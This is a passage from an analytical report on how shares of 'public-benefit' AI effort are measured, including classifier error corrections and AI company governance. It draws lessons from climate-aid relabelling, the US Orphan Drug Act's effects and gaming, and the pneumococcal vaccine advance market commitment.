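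The 76% is a share of targets, so it doesn't measure what share of AI effort goes towards them. A target that thousands of people work on counts the same as one with a single promising study. At least 17 of the 169 targets must appear on both lists, because the lists contain 128 and 58 targets, which add up to 186. One of these is ending extreme poverty. Satellite images can help identify poor areas, but AI may also raise the qualifications people need to get a job.

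Vinuesa and colleagues expect researchers and companies to publish more good news than bad. They think this bias is especially apparent in the UN's environmental goals, where they found possible benefits from AI for 93% of targets, the highest share of any group of goals. They also found only a few applications in countries without strong AI research, although many of the goals are mainly about poorer countries.

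The Commission's climate figures likewise counted possible benefits and ignored possible harms. In the budget report that the European auditors cite, by contrast, the French government classed 6.6% of spending as good for the environment, 1.7% as bad and 0.9% as mixed. AI researchers could also report separate shares for projects likely to help the public, harm it or do both.

### Counting pledges and relabelled money

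Reported climate aid can rise without any new spending. Wood and Leng's *Assessing Australia's allocation of climate adaptation aid* found that Australia's reported climate aid has grown since 2018 while its overall aid has not, and that the share of aid projects officials claimed were related to adaptation rose rapidly. Carbon Brief's *Rich countries met $100bn climate-finance goal by 'relabelling existing aid'* reports a similar charge against rich countries as a group, and notes that loans, which recipients have to repay, made up about 69% of public climate finance.

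The European Commission retroactively changed the coefficients for one infrastructure fund, which raised the fund's reported climate spending from €11 billion to €21 billion. It also mostly counted planned or committed money, some of which may never reach a project. For the European Social Fund, it counted actual spending but included national governments' contributions, so it overstated the EU's own contribution by 38%.

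Similar errors are possible with AI. The Commission has announced the same €1 billion a year for AI more than once. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Adding the value of those shares to this year's public-benefit AI spending would count money that the fund hasn't spent yet. Like the OpenAI Foundation's grants, the money may also go to something other than AI.

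Some pledges don't commit anyone to a particular amount of effort. A proposed AI pledge for the COP31 climate summit has no concrete climate targets and lets signatories choose their own steps, according to an October 2026 item on the AI Now Institute's *Press* page.

### Counting pilots that nobody deployed

Many AI projects with a social aim stop at a paper or a prototype. Vinuesa and colleagues report that a significant fraction of the studies they relied on took place in laboratories, used limited data or tested prototypes. They also found a shortage of real-world applications, such as governments using AI to forecast extreme weather. Governments may hold back because they have to protect citizens' data, guard against hackers and find staff who can run the systems.

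Some projects do reach users. Shi and colleagues describe AI systems that helped a city decide which water pipes to replace, protected wildlife from poachers and spread information about HIV prevention among homeless young people. Neither team gives the percentage of projects that reach users.

Counting failed pilots inflates the public-benefit share only if public-benefit pilots fail more often than commercial ones. Suppose 20 of 100 pilots are for public benefit. If half of each kind reach users, the public-benefit share of pilots that reach users is also 20%. But if only five of the 20 public-benefit pilots reach users, along with 40 of the 80 commercial ones, that share is 5 out of 45, or 11%.

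The second case seems more likely. A company that expects to earn money from a tool has a reason to pay for its launch and maintenance, whereas a research grant often ends when the study does.

### Correcting for classifier error

A classifier can inflate a share even if everyone agrees on the definition. Two rates describe its mistakes. Sensitivity is the percentage of genuine public-benefit papers that it accepts, and specificity is the percentage of other papers that it rejects. The observed share mixes correct and false matches:

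Observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

True share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% accepts 12% of papers. These error rates are illustrative and don't come from any of the AI studies. The true share is then (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8%. In a collection of 1,000 papers, about 82 are genuine, and the classifier accepts 74 of them. It also wrongly accepts 46 of the other 918, for a total of 120.

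When most papers don't belong in the category, small changes in specificity greatly change the estimate of the true share. The true share would be 12.4%, slightly above the observed share, if specificity were 99%, but only 2.5% if it were 90%.

Researchers often publish an F1 score instead of these two rates. F1 is the harmonic mean, a kind of average, of recall (another name for sensitivity) and precision, which is the percentage of accepted papers that are genuine. An F1 score can't show whether a share is too high or too low, because it treats the two errors alike:

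| Illustrative classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Observed share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 90% | 57% | 0.70 | 12% | 19% |
| Too generous | 57% | 90% | 0.70 | 12% | 8% |

The true share equals the observed share multiplied by precision and divided by recall, provided that precision was measured on a representative sample. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a precision of 61% when 8% of papers are genuine, but 95% on a test set where half of them are. Researchers often build such test sets because a random sample would contain few genuine examples.

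A classifier can also have a high average score but perform poorly on one category. Borst and colleagues' classifier had an average F1 of 0.82, but it scored only 0.60 for projects where adaptation was a secondary aim, compared with 0.94 for projects with no adaptation aim. People are most likely to disagree about the secondary-aim projects. Researchers could check a classifier better by reading a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected items, then publishing its sensitivity and specificity.

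### Which papers match the UN goals?

Counts of research on the UN goals depend heavily on the method. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence Technology for Mapping Research to Sustainable Development Goals*, Yin, Aryani and colleagues (2023) sorted 82,649 publications from Swinburne University of Technology in Australia. Their software scored how similar the wording of each title and abstract was to the text of each of the 17 goals. After looking at the distribution of scores and having experts check some results, they kept publications that scored above 0.4 for at least one goal.

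That left 7,403 publications, or 9% (printed in the paper as 0.09%). The 0.4 cut-off was a judgement call, and a different cut-off would have produced a different share.

The researchers also gave the task to one of OpenAI's GPT models. The two methods had at least one goal in common in about 83% of cases. This is a lenient test because the first method assigned an average of 2.6 goals to each publication it kept, and as many as 16 of the 17 to some. A publication with that many goals will match almost any answer.

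Counts from keyword searches can differ much more. Yin and colleagues describe one study that searched Web of Science, a research database, for papers naming the UN goals and found 12,176 from 2015 to 2022. Another study used 618,675 papers that the publisher Elsevier's search terms had matched to the goals. The two studies covered different collections, but much of the fiftyfold gap is probably because most researchers who work on, say, clean water never mention the goals.

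Two methods could also produce the same share while selecting different papers, so a matching total is weak evidence that either method is right unless the researchers also compare the lists of papers. A classifier trained on the results of a keyword search will tend to repeat that search's mistakes, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

### Companies that promise to benefit humanity

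Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say that their mission is to benefit humanity, so a measure based on stated purpose counts their work as public-benefit. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) examines whether the companies' legal structures make them act on their missions. Google's parent is an ordinary for-profit corporation, while OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations with extra safeguards. Lévesque concludes that all three ultimately put their financial interests ahead of their missions whenever the two conflict.

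Her explanation is that AI companies need huge amounts of money from investors. This is plausible, but three companies are too few to separate the effect of legal structure from that of needing capital. Outsiders also rarely learn about profitable products that a company decided not to release, so the companies may look more commercial than they are.

In its share offering documents, Anthropic responds to such doubts by pointing to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have little financial stake in the company. Anthropic says this makes them independent enough to check that it balances profit and mission properly. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. According to Ortutay, the trust elects only three directors and nominates a fourth, who also needs the consent of a committee that the founders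 will probably control, so the trust cannot choose a majority on its own.

OpenAI's non-profit foundation has stronger formal powers. It can appoint and remove every director of the company, according to Stokel-Walker, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which may make them less willing to use these powers. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board.

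Both companies' arrangements show who could put the mission ahead of profit, but a case where the trust or the committee stopped something profitable would be better evidence. More information may emerge now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. In *Coming Soon*, a summary of her report, Lévesque (2026) expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put mission first, but also to give activist shareholders new ways to press for it.

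### Why some shares could be too low

Most of the climate checks could only have reduced the totals. Weikmans and colleagues reread the projects that donors had labelled as adaptation, but not the unlabelled ones. The published count of 5,200 would be right only if donors had overlooked almost 3,900 genuine adaptation projects. That seems unlikely because donors had a reason to claim as many as they could, but overlooked projects may still have offset some of the overstatement.

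Projects can also do good that was not their main aim. Ritchie (2025), in *World Bank Climate Mitigation*, found that the World Bank's projects to limit climate change were rarely motivated by cutting emissions and often focused on access to energy or other infrastructure. The projects for which the bank reported an effect on emissions avoided carbon dioxide (or the equivalent in other gases) at an average cost of $26 to $43 per tonne, which Ritchie considers reasonably cost-effective. A measure that counted only projects mainly intended to cut emissions would leave out many of these.

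This doesn't justify every label. Kenny, Ramachandran and Núñez-Mujica found that the World Bank's climate projects included teacher training in Guyana and automated payments for civil servants in Afghanistan. Ritchie's cost figures cover only projects with reported emissions, which may be the ones where the bank expected good results.

Three kinds of benefit from AI are easy to miss. The first is value that users don't pay for, such as the consumer surplus of people who use chatbots for free. A measure based on who pays for the work counts the work that produces this value as commercial.

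Open publication also spreads benefits. If a company publishes a method for reading scans, a public hospital can use it for free, yet investment records show only a commercial project. But developers kept the training code private for most of last year's notable models, which probably limits this benefit.

General-purpose tools may be the largest omission from the 11% calculation, which counts no investment in infrastructure and models as public benefit. If a tenth of that money supported health, energy and education, the share would rise to 15%. The tenth is only an illustration, but the true fraction is almost certainly above zero.

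### Which measures err in which direction?

Whether the public-benefit share is overstated or understated depends on what it is supposed to show. The table compares each measure with how much AI effort benefits people who don't pay for it, which is the outcome most readers care about.

| Measure | Likely error | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Too low for consumer AI, too high for some government spending | Free users gain from commercial products; public money also pays for weapons and subsidises companies |
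| Field | Too high within the chosen fields, too low outside them | Health includes billing software; general-purpose tools count as zero |
| Purpose | Too high for companies and funders, uncertain for papers | Good intentions are easy to claim; many authors don't mention a paper's uses |
| Outcome | Too high when it counts potential | Researchers publish successes and prototypes more readily than harms and failures |

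The 11% of private investment probably overstates the money aimed at people who can't pay, because most health and energy companies plan to sell to customers who can. It could easily understate the investment that will help people who can't pay in some way. The 12% of AI papers with a societal question is harder to judge, because it may include false matches and miss papers with unstated societal uses, and nobody has published the error rates for a typical sample.

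Climate labels were overstated by a third or three-quarters, but that is not a reason to cut these figures by as much. Donors and the European Commission labeled their own climate spending and had public targets to meet, whereas independent researchers produced most of the AI shares and had no target. If governments began to require a minimum public-benefit share of AI funding, agencies and companies would have a reason to relabel what they already do.

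## Did orphan drug incentives redirect medical research?

The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 probably did shift research towards rare diseases. The best available estimate is that it raised the number of new clinical trials for long-known rare diseases by about two-thirds. But some companies defined small subsets of common diseases as separate rare diseases to collect the subsidy. About 95% of rare diseases still have no approved drug. Nearly all of this evidence uses the field measure, because researchers count trials and drugs by disease.

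### How the act works

Testing a new drug is expensive even if few people will ever need it, so companies tended to neglect rare diseases. To qualify for help under the act, a company needs an orphan designation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. The company has to show that the disease affects fewer than 200,000 Americans and that there is some scientific reason to think the drug might work. It can apply at any stage before it asks for permission to sell the drug (Fermaglich and Miller, 2023, *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions*).

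| Incentive | What the company gets | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | 25% of the cost of clinical trials (50% before a 2017 tax law) | Push |
| Research grants | Money from a pool of just over $20 million a year | Push |
| Fee waiver | No application fee, which can exceed $3 million | Push |
| Exclusivity | Seven years in which the FDA won't approve a competitor's version of the same drug for the same use | Pull |

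*Special FDA designations for drug development* divides the incentives into push and pull. The tax credit is a push incentive. A company that spent $40 million on trials could once take $20 million off its tax bill, and can now take off $10 million, whether or not the drug works. Exclusivity is a pull incentive, which has value only if the FDA approves the drug and somebody buys it.

Exclusivity is also narrower than a patent, since a competitor can still sell a different drug for the same disease. A court ruling had widened it to cover every use of a drug within a disease. Congress reversed that in 2026, as Sidley's *The evolving global landscape for orphan drug exclusivity* (2026) explains, so exclusivity now covers only the use the FDA approved.

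Under the original act, a company had to show that its drug would be unprofitable, which was difficult and expensive, and few companies responded. Congress introduced the 200,000-patient threshold in 1984, and researchers usually date the act's effect from then.

### Approvals before and after

According to a congressional survey cited in the economist Wesley Yin's *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization* (2006), companies brought 10 drugs for rare diseases to market in the decade before 1983. Fermaglich and Miller, who work at the FDA, put the rate before 1983 at about two a year. They count 882 initial orphan approvals from 1983 to 2022, or 22 a year, for 392 diseases.

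Those figures exaggerate the increase in new medicines, because a drug that wins approval for three rare diseases can count three times. *Incentives for orphan drug research and development in the United States* lists 322 orphan approvals from 1983 to 2007 but only 115 new molecular entities (active ingredients the FDA hadn't approved before), or fewer than five a year.

Even a large rise in rare-disease research wouldn't prove that the Orphan Drug Act caused it. Over the same decades, scientists sequenced the human genome, the government put a lot of money into cancer research, and companies tested more drugs of every kind. Finding out what the act added requires a comparison with similar diseases that didn't qualify for its incentives.

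### Yin's comparison

Yin used a list of 1,177 uncommon diseases that a non-profit organisation published shortly after the act passed. The list hardly changed afterwards, so companies couldn't add newly invented diseases to it. Of the diseases listed, 1,023 stayed below 200,000 American patients throughout his study and 148 stayed above. He used trade publications to count the new clinical trials for each disease from 1981 to 1994.

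| Diseases | New trials a year, 1981–83 | New trials a year, 1984–94 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,023 rare diseases | 11 | 72 | 6.4-fold |
| 148 slightly commoner diseases | 19 | 70 | 3.6-fold |

If trials for the rare diseases had grown only as fast as those for the other diseases, there would have been about 41 a year instead of 72, so roughly half of the increase would have happened anyway. On these raw counts, the act raised trials by 76%. Yin's statistical model gives 68%.

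The estimate uses only three years of data from before the change, and trials for rare diseases were already growing faster in those years (from 7 to 16, against 15 to 24 for the more common diseases). Some of the 68% may therefore come from a trend that began before the change.

The comparison also can't fully separate new research from research that companies moved from other diseases. Suppose each group would otherwise have had 100 trials, and companies shift 10 from the more common diseases to the rare ones. The rare group then has 110 trials and the other has 90, which looks like a 22% increase even though the total hasn't changed. Yin acknowledges that such a shift would make his estimate too high.

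His second test avoids some of these problems. Six diseases, including multiple sclerosis and HIV, rose above the prevalence threshold in the early 1990s and lost their orphan status. New trials for them then fell by about 30% relative to diseases of similar prevalence. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the first test.

In the first three years, new trials for rare diseases ran at almost three times the rate expected from the comparison group, but the effect later fell by more than half. For diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, most of the gain came early, which Yin takes as a sign that companies were finishing drugs they had already shelved as unprofitable. For diseases with 100,000 to 200,000 patients, the effect was larger and lasted. (Yin reports an 83% increase for this group, but his coefficient works out at 183%.) However, this group included only nine diseases,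 and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

Yin (2008) points out in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* that a tax credit lowers a company's costs without raising its revenue. The credit can therefore make some drugs profitable while drugs for much rarer diseases remain unprofitable. Suppose trials cost $100 million. A drug that would earn $60 million before trial costs loses $40 million without the credit and makes $10 million with a 50% credit. A drug for a much rarer disease that would earn $30 million loses $20 million even with the credit, so nobody develops it.

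Congress halved the orphan drug tax credit in 2017, which seems to have reduced the number of orphan drug candidates in development. In the master's thesis *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction*, Yang (2022) found fewer candidates than a comparison group would predict.

### Do larger markets attract research?

Yin's model leaves out exclusivity, so his studies provide little evidence about pull funding. Better evidence comes from cases where a drug's market grew for reasons unrelated to research.

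In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used changes in the age of the American population to study how market size affects drug development. If older people buy most of one category of drug, an ageing population enlarges that market regardless of what scientists are doing. They found that a 1% larger market led to about 5% more new non-generic drugs.

Later work found a much weaker response than Acemoglu and Linn did. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues estimate that a 1% larger market brings about 0.25% more new drugs. At that rate, a company's market would have to grow by 40% to produce 10% more new drugs, compared with 2% using Acemoglu and Linn's figure. The two studies measure markets and drugs differently, so it would be rash to design a subsidy around either number.

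*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studied three American policies that made vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government set up a fund that protected makers of certain childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to pay for flu vaccination. Officials introduced these policies to get more people vaccinated, and new research was a side effect.

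The policies affected vaccines for six diseases or groups of diseases. Finkelstein compared these with 26 others from 1983 to 1999. Each affected disease gained 1.2 to 1.3 new clinical trials a year, on top of about 0.5 before. New approvals followed after seven years or more. For each extra dollar of expected yearly sales, companies spent about 6 cents more a year on research.

Finkelstein estimates that for most of the diseases, the new research went into vaccines that companies used to compete for each other's customers, with no added benefit to society. For one disease, however, new vaccines brought larger gains than getting more people to take the old one.

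She also found no clear effect on animal testing or patents, which come earlier in the process. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins likewise found in *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry* that biomedical research didn't respond in the ten years after Medicare began covering prescription drugs. Pull funding seems good at getting companies to finish and test products, but there is little sign that it changes what scientists study.

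### Rare slices of common diseases

The main criticism of the act is that a company can make almost any disease rare by defining it narrowly. Parkinson's disease is too common to qualify, but fewer than 200,000 Americans have its late stages, and the FDA granted orphan status to a drug called Spheramine for those patients. If such a drug also helped people at earlier stages, doctors could prescribe it off-label, meaning for uses the FDA hasn't approved, and the company would receive a subsidy meant for small markets while selling to a large one. Yin offers this only as an illustration and doesn't show that the company planned it.

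He calls the practice balkanisation. It is hard to detect because a narrow disease definition can also be medically justified. For example, about 5% of non-small cell lung cancers have a rearranged ALK gene, and some drugs specifically target that change.

Yin therefore looked for patterns that the subsidy would explain but medical reasons would not. A company gains nothing by subdividing a disease that is already rare, and it loses too much by subdividing a very common one, because it can't advertise off-label uses. If the subsidy was the cause, subdivision should be most common just above the threshold of 200,000 patients. After the act, trials for qualifying subtypes did grow much more among diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients than among more common ones.

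After six diseases lost orphan status, trials for the diseases as a whole fell, while trials for subtypes small enough to qualify almost quadrupled. Doctors also prescribed orphan drugs approved for subtypes of common diseases far more often than other orphan drugs with approved markets of the same size.

Yin estimates that balkanisation accounts for at least 25 of every 100 trials that the act appeared to generate. About 10 of these would have taken place anyway under a broader label, so subsidising them produced no additional research. The other 15 were new trials, but of drugs with markets large enough not to need the subsidy. These figures are rough and depend partly on the six diseases. When he compared rare diseases with all the more common ones, he found no statistically clear increase in subdividing.

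Newer drugs show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases*, Kesselheim, Treasure and Joffe (2017) classed 13 of the 84 orphan drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2015, or about 15%, as treatments for a subset of a more common disease, identified by a genetic or other test. Two of the 13 treat cystic fibrosis, which is rare as a whole, so they would have qualified as orphan drugs anyway. Without those two, the share is 13%.

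These drugs took a median of 4.6 years to go from the first human trials to the application for approval, compared with 6.9 years for cancer drugs without orphan status. All eight of the cancer drugs that were approved before 2015 and listed in a leading set of treatment guidelines had at least one recommended off-label use. The researchers didn't measure how often doctors prescribed the drugs for those uses.

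As a remedy, Yin proposes charging a company a fee once off-label sales of its orphan drug reach a certain level, though he notes that this would also discourage companies from looking for new uses. Kesselheim and colleagues suggest counting everyone whose illness involves the drug's target. A drug aimed at ALK mutations would then qualify only if fewer than 200,000 people had such a mutation across all cancers.

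Defenders of the act, such as Fermaglich and Miller, reply that most rare diseases still have no treatment, so companies need more encouragement. They are right about the need, but it is a weak defence of subsidies for lung cancer subtypes, which do nothing for a child with an untreated enzyme disorder. A better defence, based on Yin's own figures, is that a rule strict enough to exclude every drug that came from balkanisation would probably have excluded some real advances too. He estimates that about 60 of the first 240 orphan drugs came from balkanisation and another 60 were real advances in treating particular groups of patients.

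### Orphan drugs that earn billions

Critics also object that many orphan drugs no longer need a subsidy. One told Medical Xpress (2023) that a company can earn the same by charging a million people $1 each or one person $1 million. Families USA (2025), a patient advocacy group, cites gross profit margins above 80% in the rare disease industry. Gross margins leave out the cost of research, so they don't show how profitable these drugs are. But *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* concludes that the most profitable price for a new orphan drug has risen since 1983, and that many face little competition even after their legal protection ends. Companies should therefore need less help than they did then.

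The best-known example is Keytruda, a cancer drug made by Merck. The FDA first approved it in 2014 as an orphan drug for melanoma, a skin cancer, and a year later for lung cancer, which is not rare. Medicare and its patients spent $5.6 billion on it in 2023. This history doesn't prove that Merck gamed the orphan drug incentives, because it may have started with the cancer in which it had the earliest results.

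Orphan status can now also protect a drug's price. The 2022 Inflation Reduction Act required Medicare to negotiate the prices of some expensive drugs but exempted those that treat only one rare disease. Companies complained that this punished them for testing a drug on a second rare disease. The National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry group, found that 48% fewer drugs received a second orphan designation after the law, according to MedPath's *Senate Republicans drop orphan drug exemptions from Trump tax bill*. This before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as the approval counts.

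In July 2025 Congress extended the exemption to drugs that treat several rare diseases. It also changed when the waiting period for Medicare negotiation starts for orphan drugs, so that it now begins only when the FDA approves a non-orphan use. The wait is 7 years for conventional drugs and 11 for biologics (drugs made from living cells). The changes apply to negotiated prices from 2028.

KFF's *People with Medicare Will Face Higher Costs for Some Orphan Drugs* (2025) reports that Keytruda's first 13 months on the market no longer count toward eligibility for Medicare price negotiation, which delays its earliest negotiated price from 2028 to 2029. If negotiation cut the price by 22%, the average in Medicare's first round, the year's delay would cost Medicare about $1.2 billion in savings at 2023 spending levels. Three other cancer drugs, Jakafi, Venclexta and Darzalex, are exempt from negotiation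 unless they are approved for a non-orphan use. The Congressional Budget Office expects the changes to cost Medicare $8.8 billion from 2025 to 2034.

The new rule could also discourage research on common diseases, since approval for one starts the waiting period before price negotiation. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Rare Disease Drugmakers Shift Plans After Win in Trump Megabill* has never heard of a company declining to study a common disease for such reasons. Companies would gain more by testing a drug on rare diseases first and common ones later. It is too early to tell whether they are doing so.

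### What moved, and which diseases were left out

The act mainly shifted late-stage work toward rare diseases. Companies tested more drugs for these diseases, and many of the drugs tested for the rarest ones probably already existed. Patients seem to have benefited. The economist Frank Lichtenberg, quoted by the Pacific Research Institute (2017), a free-market think tank, estimated that the first 216 orphan drugs would ultimately prevent about 108,000 deaths. That total counts deaths prevented by every drug approved since 1983, including those that companies would have developed without the act.

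The public pays for this through tax credits and high prices. Yin cites budget forecasts that the credit would cost almost $1 billion over ten years. Insurers and patients pay far more than that for the drugs. In 2023, Medicare and its patients spent an average of $138,200 on each person who took Jakafi, a treatment for blood cancers.

Research on common diseases may also have suffered. In 2022, 49% of the new drugs the FDA approved were for rare diseases, and some critics worry that companies are neglecting conditions such as Alzheimer's. Finkelstein found no sign that vaccine research on other diseases slowed when companies did more research on the six favoured diseases, but nobody has settled the question for orphan drugs.

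Research attention is spread very unevenly across rare diseases. By 2022, companies had obtained at least one orphan designation for only 1,079 of the estimated 7,000 to 10,000. Just 54 of those 1,079 diseases account for 46% of all designations. Pancreatic cancer alone has 185, while 442 diseases have one each. Cancers account for 38% of both designations and initial approvals, partly because companies had more publicly funded research to build on. In Yin's data, almost 800 of the 1,023 long-known rare diseases had no new trial in the eleven years after Congress set the threshold.

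The orphan drug threshold counts only American patients, so malaria is legally a rare disease. Over 40 years, malaria drugs received 28 orphan designations and six initial approvals. A tax credit makes a malaria trial cheaper, but most people with malaria live in poor countries and can't pay much for the drug. Advance market commitments and priority review vouchers are meant to supply the missing revenue.

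## Did advance market commitments and prizes redirect research?

The first large advance market commitment, which subsidised pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries from 2009, probably got the vaccine to children sooner. It did little to redirect research, because companies had nearly finished the vaccines before donors made their offer. Evidence is mixed on whether priority review vouchers changed what companies study. A newer commitment to buy carbon removal has attracted many companies, but they have made few deliveries so far. Researchers judge the vaccine programme partly by the outcome measure, estimating how many children benefited, and the vouchers mostly by the field measure, counting projects by disease.

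### Why the promise has to come first

Economists designed advance market commitments to solve the hold-up problem. Suppose a company must spend $300 million to develop a vaccine and build a factory, and can then make 100 million doses for $1 each. It needs $4 a dose to break even. But once it has spent the $300 million, it is better off selling at $2 than not selling at all, and a government that buys for a whole country can bargain hard. A company that expects to get only $2 a dose would lose $200 million, so it never starts, and the government gets no vaccine even if it was willing to pay $4.

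A binding promise to pay $4, made before the company invests, removes the problem. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) gives another reason besides poverty why companies neglect vaccines for poor countries: people who skip vaccination still benefit when others' vaccinations slow the disease.

The form of the promise matters too. With a simple subsidy per dose, a sole supplier could build a small factory and collect the whole fund slowly, since a bigger factory would only let it collect the same money faster. Kremer and his co-authors recommend tying each company's share of the fund to how much it commits to supply.

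The right design also depends on how close the product is to completion. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) shows this with a formal model. If the product is years away, the money has to encourage research, and the funder knows less than the researchers about the chance of success. If the product is nearly ready, the money mainly has to encourage companies to build enough production capacity.

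### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine in 2007. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009.

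Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011) sets out the terms. A company had to offer at least 10 million doses a year for at least ten years, and its promise determined its share of the money:

Share of the fund = $1.5 billion × (doses promised per year ÷ 200 million)

The company received $7 a dose until it had used up its share. After that it received a "tail price" of at most $3.50, although an independent committee could raise the cap for inflation or higher costs. Gavi and the recipient countries paid the tail price from the start, so the $1.5 billion covered only the difference between that price and $7.

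The drug company GSK signed one of the first two contracts in March 2010. According to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, the company promised 30 million doses a year for up to ten years, at a tail price of $3.50.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the fund | 30 million ÷ 200 million | 15% |
| Share in dollars | 15% × $1.5 billion | $225 million |
| Top-up per dose | $7 − $3.50 | $3.50 |
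| Doses that earn the top-up | $225 million ÷ $3.50 | 64.3 million |
| All doses over ten years | 30 million × 10 | 300 million |
| Income if Gavi buys them all | 300 million × $3.50 + $225 million | $1.275 billion |

About 21% of the doses would earn the top-up, and GSK would receive an average of $4.25 a dose. The actual average will be lower because GSK cut its tail price to $3.05 starting in 2017.

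The guarantee was much weaker than these totals suggest. Under the standard contract, UNICEF, the United Nations agency that buys vaccines for Gavi, had to order only 20% of the promised annual supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. GSK was therefore guaranteed orders for 13.5 million doses, worth $94.5 million at $7 each. Donors had fixed the price in advance but guaranteed hardly any of the quantity, so GSK still had to rely on Gavi's demand forecasts. In 2013 Gavi offered Pfizer, the other early supplier, a guarantee covering 80% of its contracted doses for 2013 to 2015, and got a lower price in return.

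### How many children did it reach?

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine and receiving enough doses each year for more than 50 million children. By 2018, nearly half the children in Gavi countries were getting the full course, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues report an estimate that the vaccine has saved 700,000 lives, including those of children who would have received it without the commitment.

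One estimate of the commitment's effect comes from comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine for rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought both over a similar period, but the rotavirus vaccine had no advance market commitment. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. If it had caught up at the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

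A comparison with only one other vaccine can't establish the commitment's effect. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews, describes the estimates as "spreadsheet empirics". All three economists helped design the commitment, though they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* credits the commitment with an important role but lists other causes, including an earlier, strong WHO recommendation and a separate Gavi programme to speed up vaccine introduction.

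The economists' best argument is that the vaccine was so cost-effective that even a small chance that the commitment sped up vaccination would justify it. At the programme's early prices, each year of healthy life gained cost about $83.

### Did it redirect research?

Judging by the timing, the advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines redirected very little research. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but it was expensive and covered the strains common in rich countries. Vaccines for the strains common in poor countries were already in late-stage trials when donors made their pledges. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* notes that GSK and Pfizer entered the market just before the commitment launched. The companies might have expected an offer of this kind, since economists had proposed one in 2004, but they had probably begun the research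 before then.

The best candidate for redirected research is a third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, which qualified in 2019. UNICEF had held back part of the fund to attract new suppliers, and in 2020 the institute won a contract for 10 million doses a year at a tail price of $2, with a $75 million share of the fund. But Kremer and colleagues note that the vaccine also received substantial push funding, so its development can't be attributed to the commitment alone.

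The pilot is therefore mainly evidence about production and access. This fits Finkelstein's finding that more profitable vaccine markets led to more clinical trials but had no clear effect on earlier research.

### Was the price too high?

In *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) argues that donors overpaid Pfizer and GSK, which received 82% of the $1.5 billion. MSF says the designers didn't know what the vaccines cost to make and had too little expertise to negotiate, so a price cap below $3.50 might have been enough. It also says the contracts did nothing to help manufacturers in developing countries learn to make the vaccine.

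The subsidy also did not prevent shortages. Pfizer and GSK built only enough capacity for their contracts, which Gavi had based on forecasts that turned out to be too low. MSF reports that supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

High pneumococcal vaccine prices also left Gavi with less money for other vaccines. Pneumococcal vaccine made up about 43% of Gavi's vaccine spending from 2016 to 2020, according to *Development strategy and lessons learned for a 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine (PNEUMOSIL®)*, an account of the Serum Institute's project.

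Kremer and colleagues reply that the relevant figure is the lowest price a company would accept, which can be well above its manufacturing cost. A company has to pay for the factory, and it may fear that a low price for poor countries will lead richer ones to demand the same. Lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose, and the US government $137.

They also argue that offering too little is a much worse mistake than offering too much, because children die if the companies refuse. How much risk is acceptable depends on what else the savings could buy:

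| Cost of a healthy year of life through other health spending | Risk of refusal above which $3.50 is better than $2 |
|---|---|
| $1,638 (income per person in Gavi countries) | 1.5% |
| $500 | 5.4% |
| $150 | 25.4% |

The first row strongly supports the higher price. The last row gives the designers' choice much less support, and it may be the most realistic, since the pneumococcal vaccine cost only $83 per healthy year. If Gavi could have spent the savings on similarly cost-effective vaccines, a lower offer would have been worth a considerable risk.

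Both companies kept supplying the vaccine after they cut their prices, and the economists accept that at least one would probably have taken part for less. MSF seems right that donors could have paid less, although nobody could have been sure of that in 2009.

### Other targets, near and far

Later programmes offered similar rewards for products at very different stages.

| Programme | State of the technology at the start | What the developer has to do to be paid |
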